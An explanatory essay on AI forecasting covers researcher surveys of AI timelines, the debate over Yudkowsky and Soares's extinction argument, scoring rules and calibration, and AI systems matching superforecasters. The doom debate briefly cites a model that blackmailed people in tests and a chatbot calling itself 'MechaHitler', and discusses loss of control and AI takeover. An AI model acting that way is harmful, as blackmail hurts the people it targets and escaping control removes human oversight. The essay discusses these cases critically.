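*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent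 gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

The two events are nearly the same. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation could remain unautomated, let alone for 69 years. Both questions came with instructions to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". A gap between the two forecasts has appeared in every survey, not only in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, put even odds of full automation 122 years away.

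| Survey | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they offer several possible explanations. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Or they may have ignored the instruction and imagined employers replacing everyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, accidentally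 lends some support to this last idea. It describes the 2116 figure as requiring not only capability but also "economic deployment", which the survey's respondents were told not to assume.

The way the question was framed also changed the answers. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years ("when will the chance be 50%?"). The other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). The first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task 17 years away, around 2040, while the second group's put it 34 years away, around 2057. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight, which produced the well-known estimate of 2047.

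The answers about extinction are inconsistent. Respondents asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A separate group, asked about the same outcome arising specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. But the second possibility can't be more likely than the first, which includes it. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen examples of low-probability events.

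Other surveys define the target differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined it as AI doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. That is far easier than doing every task better, and it omits the condition about cost. A claim that "experts expect human-level AI by" some year therefore means little without the wording of the question. However, the forecast dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 both when the question was about tasks and when it was about occupations.

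None of these definitions specifies who would decide whether it had been met. For its narrower milestones, the 2023 survey counted something as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. If no laboratory tries, people will have to argue about whether one could have done it.

### Whether the argument for extinction can fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has warned about AI for two decades. In September 2025 they published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They argue partly by analogy with evolution. Someone who knew only what natural selection had favoured in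 early humans could hardly have foreseen that their descendants would love ice cream. Likewise, they say, nobody can foresee what an AI will want once it has gained power, and it is very unlikely to want what people want.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case made in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is closer to theology than to science. They work at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the book being wrong. They want its theory to make predictions about today's AI systems, and they consider it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what superintelligent systems will do. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models or how easily developers would get them to behave well, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

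Yudkowsky and Soares cite present-day misbehaviour, mostly in an online appendix to the book, where their examples include a model that blackmailed people in tests and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". But they give little weight to good behaviour, arguing that developers train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be a kind gesture or part of a plot to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot there is no reason to believe in one.

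Yudkowsky and Soares answer the demand for predictions about the path by arguing that a theory may firmly predict an endpoint even if it predicts the path poorly. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes a passage in which they give two examples. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but everybody knows that the ice will melt. Similarly, nobody can say which numbers a lottery player will pick, only that the player will lose.

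This is a good form of argument but, like Vinge's prediction of a singularity, it needs a separate reason to expect the endpoint. For the ice, that reason is thermodynamics, which people have tested on many other things, and for the lottery it is arithmetic. For AI, the reason offered is that most possible goals would be bad for humanity if a powerful AI pursued them. Even if that is true, developers do not pick goals at random, so the risk depends on the share of bad goals among those that training tends to produce. Barnett and colleagues reasonably argue that training may give people much closer control over the result than evolution had over human desires, because training adjusts every connection in a network directly, whereas evolution could work only through the genome.

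Their own case is inconsistent, though. They say that the book's theory would most naturally predict that AIs would be caught plotting murder, and that this rarely happens. If so, the theory is falsifiable, because it makes a prediction about present systems, and that prediction is doing badly. They also dismiss the blackmail and the antisemitism as "distinctly human" rather than alien. But humans have done almost every kind of bad thing, so it is hard to think what an AI could do that would count against the theory that its drives are human.

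### What should change a believer's mind

According to Lawfare's review of the book, the danger depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. People can collect evidence on all three before any catastrophe occurs.

To study the difficulty of alignment, researchers could train models on known data, write down predictions of how each will behave when given new powers in an unfamiliar setting, and then test those predictions. Belief in the book's thesis should fall if the predictions keep proving right, and rise if they keep proving wrong or if fixes that work on one generation of models fail on the next, more capable one. The chance of an AI takeover is harder to study safely, but contests between AI systems and human defenders of a sealed computer network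 would provide some evidence.

The two sides already disagree about what will happen before superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers will get only one try, because an AI goes from being too weak to resist to being too strong to stop. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AI is like Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't conquer the world either. Years of noticeable failures that people manage to correct would favour Barnett and colleagues' view, while large, unexpected jumps in ability from one model to the next would favour Yudkowsky and Soares's.

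Whichever observations Yudkowsky and Soares choose, probability theory requires a person's current belief to equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold after looking, weighted by how likely each result is. So if seeing an AI blackmail somebody raises belief in catastrophe, not seeing it must lower that belief at least a little. Suppose that blackmail has a 20% chance of turning up in a test if the book is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. Someone who starts at 10% should move to about 31% on seeing it and to about 8.6% on not seeing it. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat bad behaviour as strong evidence for their claim and good behaviour as weak evidence against it, but they can't disregard good behaviour entirely. The four-to-one ratio probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because testers who examine many models and try hard to provoke them will find some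 misbehaviour whether the book is right or wrong.

Optimists can also claim to know what AI will achieve without saying how or when, as Altman does with the word "eventually". But if AI is to end disease by about 2035, as Hassabis thought it might, then well before that a growing share of the drugs it designs should be succeeding in human trials, and American regulators should be approving far more than their usual 50 or so new drugs a year. If that isn't happening by 2030, belief in the 2035 date should drop sharply. Musk's prediction that work will be optional in 10 to 20 years implies that people with ordinary incomes will start choosing not to work, which would show up in national labour surveys. Anyone who would count a cure for pancreatic cancer as evidence for the great promise must also count a run of failed trials as evidence against it.

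### When the date passes

In December 1954 a small group in a Chicago suburb waited for flying saucers. Dorothy Martin, a housewife who believed that aliens sent her messages, had told them that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that the aliens would rescue believers first. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, had infiltrated the group. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they wrote that the believers, who had previously shunned recruits, accepted a new message that their goodness had averted the flood, and eagerly began to spread the news. The book helped to launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with events, and became the standard evidence that believers grow more zealous when a prophecy fails.

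Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been looking for recruits for months. In early December Martin spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and on 18 December she lectured a visiting airman for an hour and a half. Festinger and his colleagues classed the first conversation as minimal recruiting and the second as zeal. They also interfered with the group, which revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned and announced that his doubts had gone. She wrote the message that the book made famous only after he returned. Later studies of other groups with failed prophecies,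 including Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses, generally found that recruitment did not increase, and in some cases it fell.

Kelly is convincing about the recruiting and the interference. His claim that the group quickly abandoned its beliefs is a little less secure. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her two most important followers, said "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly takes these remarks as backing down, but they also look like attempts to reword a failed prediction. Both went on believing in messages from space. The case no longer supports the idea that failure makes believers louder, and critics who compare people worried about AI to a doomsday cult should stop relying on it. It is compatible with a less dramatic response, in which people drop the date, redescribe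 the event and keep their outlook.

One precaution is to set a date in advance for reconsidering a forecast. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from about June 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, suggests that members rethink their focus on doom if things in January 2028 feel "basically like" they did when it was written. The year came from AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. The post compares setting such a date to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a set level. The concern is that talk of AI's danger may resemble a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise for ever without getting any higher.

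The main weakness, as the first reply pointed out, is that most people with fairly short timelines expected the critical period to be about 2032 to 2037, so a quiet 2028 would not surprise them. If superintelligence has not arrived by 2028, someone who gave it an 80% chance should seriously doubt their view, but someone who gave it 20% already expected not to see it and should change their mind only slightly. Each forecaster therefore needs a test date based on their own forecast, and 2028 is a fair test only of people who were confident that superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2027. The condition also needs to be clearer, because the post admits that it can't define "basically like it does today", and AI has changed so much since June 2025 that both sides could already claim that the wording supports them.

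Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers to dates. They suggest, for instance, that planners who assume slow progress should revise that assumption once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or once more than half of AI research is substantially automated. A trigger can be met early, which prompts planners to revise sooner. But a trigger that is never met doesn't force anybody to reconsider, so people who expect rapid progress need a deadline too. "Substantially automated" also needs a measure and somebody to apply it.

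### Updating and moving the goal

Forecasters can reasonably change their forecasts. When Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, the date for machines beating people at every task was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, though it had moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022. They had kept the definition and reported the old figure beside the new one, and the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys had given researchers good reason to think again. Laughead's remark about spirits, by contrast, changed the meaning of the prediction after it had failed. A forecaster who says "I gave 70% to this by 2030, it didn't happen, and I now give 40% to the same thing by 2035" admits an error and risks being wrong again, unlike one who says that the thing has happened "in a sense".

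People who didn't write down their forecasts beforehand cannot easily make up for it later. Commenting on Jotto999's post about whether Yudkowsky had earned his reputation as a forecaster, Zack Davis observed that judging afterwards whose outlook had left them "less surprised" by events is too subjective to count as a record. Finding reasons why one's views fit what happened isn't much harder than finding reasons for the views in the first place.

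A forecaster can keep pushing back the date of AGI in good faith. Suppose someone thinks AGI has about a 6.7% chance of arriving each year, which gives it a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. If it hasn't arrived after five years, the chance for the next ten is still 50%, so they can consistently keep saying that AGI is probably about ten years away. But they should become less confident in the 6.7% figure as years pass without AGI. If the figure were right, there would be only a one in four chance of seeing no AGI in 20 years. After such a wait, the odds on their view against the view that AGI is impossible should be a quarter of what they were at the start.

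## Scoring forecasts, and what a good score does not show

Once the date on a forecast has passed and its resolution criteria have settled what happened, anyone can score it. The commonest score comes from meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. It takes the gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages over all N forecasts:

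Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −(1/N) Σ ln(probability given to what happened)

For both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, lower is better and zero is perfect. Someone who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.693.

Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Boris, assess the same ten events, five of which happen.

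| Events | Happened? | Anna | Boris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | yes | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | no | 80% | 99% |
| 6 to 9 | no | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | yes | 20% | 1% |

Anna's Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.160, and Boris's is (8 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.9801)/10 = 0.196. Both are better than the 0.25 scored by someone who always says 50%. Anna's logarithmic score is (8 × 0.223 + 2 × 1.609)/10 = 0.500, but Boris's is (8 × 0.010 + 2 × 4.605)/10 = 0.929, which is worse than the 0.693 for always saying 50%.

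Boris's forecasts were therefore worth listening to under one rule but not under the other. The logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. This makes it the better rule for rare disasters. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, barely different from the 1.00 for a forecaster who gave it a one-in-a-million chance. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 13.8.

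### Why honesty pays, usually

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. Suppose Anna thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she states p, she expects a Brier score of

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²,

which is lowest when p is 0.7. If she exaggerates and says 100%, she expects 0.30 instead of 0.21. The squaring matters here. A rule that simply averaged the gaps would give her an expected 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so it would pay her to exaggerate.

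When only first place counts, forecasters have a reason to misstate their probabilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who is answering many questions about American politics in 2025 and thinks the 2024 presidential election is a toss-up. That person's best chance of coming first is to pick a candidate and answer every question as if that candidate had already won. Half the time this scores very badly, but the other half it beats everyone who answered honestly. In a contest with hundreds of people or programs, the winner may well have gambled this way and been lucky.

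### The three parts of a Brier score

To see where a Brier score comes from, group the forecasts by the probability stated. The score then splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group of events and how often those events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is large when a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. Base uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency, so it depends only on the events.

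| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Boris | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.196 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Anna and Boris sorted the events identically. He did worse only because the events to which he gave 99% happened 80% of the time.

The person in the bottom row always states the base rate. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless, because they don't indicate which five events will happen. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) makes the same point with a town where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first tells people which days it will rain.

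Base uncertainty also makes it misleading to compare scores on different questions. If an event happens one time in a hundred, someone who always says 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks far better than Anna's 0.16 but takes no skill beyond knowing the base rate. For this reason, Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that forecasters can be ranked only against each other. His *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* shows how much subjects differ. In a study of sport, skilled forecasts beat always saying 50% by about 0.04 Brier points, while professionals on Metaculus, where most of the questions are geopolitical, beat it by about 0.13. Sport is hard to predict by design, because leagues try to match their teams evenly.

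### Telling 1% from 10%

Suppose one forecaster gives some kind of disaster a 1% chance in each trial and another gives it 10%. Each time it fails to happen, the evidence favours the 1% forecaster by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. After n independent trials without a disaster, the likelihood ratio is

(0.99/0.90)ⁿ

Someone who began with no preference between the two forecasters should give the 1% forecaster only a 52% chance of being right after one trial, or odds of 1.1 to 1. The odds reach about 10 to 1 after 24 trials.

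If people are still here in September 2036, that will favour a critic who gave extinction a 1% chance over Hubinger by only 1.1 to 1. Checking every month doesn't help, because the monthly ratios multiply to the same 1.1 over the decade. If the forecasts were about a disaster that people survive, a single occurrence would favour a forecaster who gave it 10% over one who gave it 1% by 10 to 1.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, frame the general problem as one of testing forecasters. A fair test should almost always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, so a test based on one event has to pass nearly everyone. For example, a test that fails truthful forecasters at most 5% of the time can't fail someone who gave an event a 10% chance, even if the event happens, because a forecaster who correctly said 10% would then fail 10% of the time.

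The evidence for a one-off forecast therefore has to come from the argument behind it or from the forecaster's record on other questions. The record helps only if skill on those questions carries over to this one.

### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

Philip Tetlock began collecting such records in the 1980s. He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and over two decades they put probabilities on questions such as whether apartheid would end peacefully and whether Quebec would leave Canada. He ended up with 82,361 forecasts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, sums up the result of the 2005 book: specialists were barely better than chimpanzees throwing darts. (There were no chimpanzees. The phrase stands for someone who treats every outcome as equally likely.)

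Foster and Vohra quote a finding of Tetlock's that bears directly on promises and warnings about AI. Between 1985 and 2005, people he called "boomsters" made ten-year forecasts of great improvements, such as tranquillity in the Middle East. They gave these scenarios a 65% chance, and 15% of them happened. "Doomsters" gave their bleak scenarios a 70% chance, and 12% happened. Someone who said exactly 65% each time, with the boomsters' result, would have a Brier score of about 0.38, and someone who said 70% each time, with the doomsters' result, would have about 0.44. Both would have done better by saying 50% to everything. This is a good reason to distrust confidence in dramatic change within ten years, for better or worse, though it doesn't show that any particular scenario about AI is wrong.

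The more encouraging evidence comes from a contest that IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed for the best Brier score. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, thousands of people made over a million forecasts on hundreds of questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by April 2013. The questions typically resolved within 12 months. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, used volunteers from around the world and won the first two rounds.

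Each year the project picked out its most accurate 2% and called them superforecasters. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of them kept that rank the following year. If the rankings had depended only on luck, about 2% would have. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters were more intelligent, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about politics than the other volunteers, and they spent more time updating their forecasts. Training in probability and working in teams also improved accuracy. The tournament established that, for events less than about a year away, forecasting skill exists, lasts and can partly be learned.

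Much less is known about accuracy over decades. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from old forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to judge, others were impossible to check, and few came with probabilities.

The best exception is a set of forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these judgments of risk over 5, 10 and 25 years in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy tends to fall over longer periods, but it falls faster on some subjects than on others.

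This is evidence that expertise can be useful over decades, and it counts against dismissing all long forecasts. But Tetlock and colleagues chose things that rarely change, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance". Few countries build a nuclear bomb in any decade, and those trying to do so usually leave signs for years beforehand. Forecasting what AI will do to the world by 2050 is probably harder, because the subject changes quickly and has no comparable record.

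### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject, which makes a good calibration record less reassuring. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, even if an adversary who knows the method chooses the events.

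The randomness is essential because without it the enemy could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast was badly wrong. Foster and Vohra's later proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and the enemy. If the enemy had to announce a strategy first, the forecaster could work out the true chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest percentage point, and be calibrated. But when one side's loss is the other's gain and both can randomise, it makes no difference who has to announce a strategy first. So some randomised strategy must keep the forecaster calibrated whatever the enemy does.

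Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, turned this sort of result into a simple recipe, in which the forecaster corrects past errors instead of trying to foresee anything. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, give the simplest version. It aims only to make the average forecast match how often the event happens:

1. Start a running total at zero.
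2. If the total is above zero, forecast 100%. Otherwise forecast 0%.
3. When the outcome is known, add the outcome (1 or 0) to the total, subtract the forecast (1 or 0), and go back to step 2.

Suppose a forecaster first predicts 0 and then always repeats the previous outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. If the outcomes are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, the forecasts will be 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, and both add up to three. The two totals never differ by more than 1, so after 1,000 forecasts the average forecast is within 0.001 of the actual frequency, whatever caused the events.

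In Foster and Hart's town, it rains every other day. If the first day is wet, the recipe gives forecasts of 0%, 100%, 0%, 100%, and every one is wrong. Its Brier score is 1, the worst possible, even though its average forecast of 50% matches how often it rains.

Matching the average is a weaker achievement than calibration, which requires a match at every stated probability. To get that (at least approximately), Vovk and colleagues keep track of past errors at each level of confidence. For any probability p that the forecaster might state next, they calculate

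S(p) = Σ K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where pᵢ and yᵢ are the past forecasts and outcomes, and the weight K is large when pᵢ is close to p. If it has rained more often than expected after forecasts of around 70%, then S(0.7) will be positive. The forecaster states the probability at which S is zero, or 100% if S is positive everywhere, or 0% if it is negative everywhere.

Vovk and colleagues explain why this works by imagining a sceptic who bets S(p) on rain at the forecaster's own odds and wins S(p)(y − p). When S(p) is zero, the sceptic bets nothing. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster says 100%, and the sceptic can only lose or break even. The same is true if S is negative everywhere and the forecaster says 0%. The sceptic therefore never makes money from any pattern in the past errors, and the forecaster needs no theory of rain to ensure this.

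In an example from Perdomo and Recht, a forecaster must give a figure each day so that the day's result falls below it 90% of the time. The forecaster can say "infinity" on nine days out of ten and "minus infinity" on the tenth, and be right exactly as often as required without looking at the data. Similarly, a forecaster could give 90% ranges for the arrival of AGI that are so wide they could hardly miss.

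### Whether forecasting skill is understanding

People who understand a system should be able to predict it over some period, but Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (2026) that people who can predict a system don't necessarily understand it. He says mathematics proves this. He notes that superforecasters themselves advise people to find a reference class, take the base rate, adjust it a little for news and monitor their calibration. A computer could do all of that, he says, without any knowledge of the subject. In his view, a forecaster with no model of the world can game every standard measure, including proper scoring rules.

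He is right about calibration, but the argument is weaker against discrimination. Foster and Hart show that the Brier score can't in general be forced down to zero. If rain is a fair coin toss, nobody can do better than about 0.25 in the long run, and if there is a pattern, only a forecaster who picks up on it will score better. They also show that anyone can mechanically remove another forecaster's calibration error by replacing each forecast with how often the event has happened after that forecast in the past. Once Boris had a long enough record, his 99% would become 80%, and he would score about as well as Anna. But the procedure relies on Boris's sorting of the events and can't produce its own.

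Recht could answer that a forecaster can get discrimination from other people's forecasts. Perdomo and Recht describe a method that combines the forecasts of N experts and, over T questions, gets an average Brier score at most ln(N)/(2T) worse than that of the best expert. With 100 experts and 1,000 questions, the difference is at most 0.0023. The method requires no knowledge of the subject, but it guarantees a good score only if at least one of the experts has one. Perdomo and Recht make a similar point when they write that these methods are useful only against meaningful baselines.

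The methods also require the outcome of each forecast before the next ones are made. Someone forecasting the effects of superintelligence has no such outcomes to learn from. A person who discriminates well between what will and won't happen on new kinds of question, without past errors to learn from, has probably understood something, though perhaps only which old cases the new one resembles.

### AI systems as forecasters

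AI systems have made this a practical question, because some now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test with two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions are about series such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market" questions come from prediction websites. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that language models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

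Parity came slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. By October, according to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9 on an index where 50 is a coin toss and 100 is perfect foresight. The best AI system scored 68.8 and ordinary people scored 62.8.

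Metaculus got a similar result with a different design. In early 2026 it ran a tournament with 297 scored questions for 173 forecasting programs, 62 of its own and 111 from other developers. It compared the ten best programs with ten professional forecasters on some of the questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals scored 1.25 points more per question, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier.

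There are good reasons to be cautious about ForecastBench. "Indistinguishable" means that the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that there isn't one. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the institute admits that its statistical adjustment for this gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, only require looking up data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.

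The company's more serious complaint is about copying. ForecastBench gave the systems the current market price, and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the prices they had been given. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and after correcting for the number of tests, none did better. A Cassi system and the median superforecaster came closest, but neither showed that it had information beyond the market price on these questions. These results are an example of what Perdomo and Recht call borrowed discrimination.

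Tests on past events have a different flaw, which is that some questions reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking a system in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an examiner in 2025 could know the answer only if it was "no". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test, and 10% in another, revealed their answers this way. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid the problem by asking about events that have not happened yet.

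Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), partly because AI systems held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. He attributes their success largely to speed and thoroughness. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and, for another question, followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He now thinks judgment matters less than he used to believe, because people often use it in place of research they don't have time to do.

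That account fits Recht's view quite well, because a machine that can find a base rate for almost everything needs less insight. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) also found that, without defences, a single fake news article reversed 74% of AI systems' forecasts in one test and 82% in another, although fake news can fool people too. Better evidence of understanding comes from outside forecasting, in mathematics, because a proof shows the reasoning that a probability leaves out. De Neufville doubted that language models could produce new insights until they began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

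The systems are also starting to answer questions about a much more distant future than any they have been tested on. Alexander asked one for the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in America would halve by 2040, which a group of philanthropists hopes to bring about. After five minutes and $8 of computing, it estimated 7%. A system from Preseen estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the question. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have started from the same base rates, in which case they would all be wrong if AI changed medicine as much as Hassabis expects.

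## How forecasts about AI have turned out

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky, another founder, was convinced in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. People who think AI is overhyped today often cite this history.

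Muehlhauser (2016) traced the famous predictions to their sources and found that the hype was real but less widespread than its reputation suggests. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face service, so he may not have meant human-level AI. The most extreme prediction appeared in Life magazine in 1970, where Minsky supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the reporter also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, which casts some doubt on the article's accuracy. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The largest group therefore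 expected them after 2022, which now looks sensible.

Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks, and few experts then talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. So the early failures are better evidence about a handful of prominent optimists than about what the field believed.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, 62 by experts and 33 by others. The experts' dates often differed by fifty years or more. Their most common answer, given by 34% of them, was 16 to 25 years from the time of writing. Among the non-experts, 39% gave the same answer. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years away is close enough to interest people, but the forecaster will probably have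 retired by then. Armstrong and Sotala also found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life, which contradicts the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

They attribute the lack of skill to missing feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, but people who predicted human-level AI had learned only that it hadn't happened yet. This is a reason to ignore the predicted dates, but not a reason to expect human-level AI later than predicted, because a guess made without skill can be too late as easily as too early.

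### Milestones and test scores

Forecasts of narrower achievements can be checked sooner. The 2016 survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace led, which put full automation of labour more than a century away, also covered 32 specific milestones, including folding laundry, writing a school history essay and beating people at the video game Angry Birds. In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the 352 researchers' answers by comparing the year by which they gave each milestone a 50% chance of happening with the year it happened. They predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90% ranges was Angry Birds, at which people stayed ahead of AI for longer than the range allowed.

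Grace repeated the questions with a mostly new set of researchers in summer 2022, and this time the answers were very inaccurate. Nine milestones had arrived before the researchers' median dates, eight of them outside the 90% ranges. For example, an AI had beaten poker champions in 2019, but the researchers expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five more milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years. Alexander suspects that people answering such questions choose a number of years that sounds right for something "hard, but not impossible", whatever year they are asked. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved back by three years.

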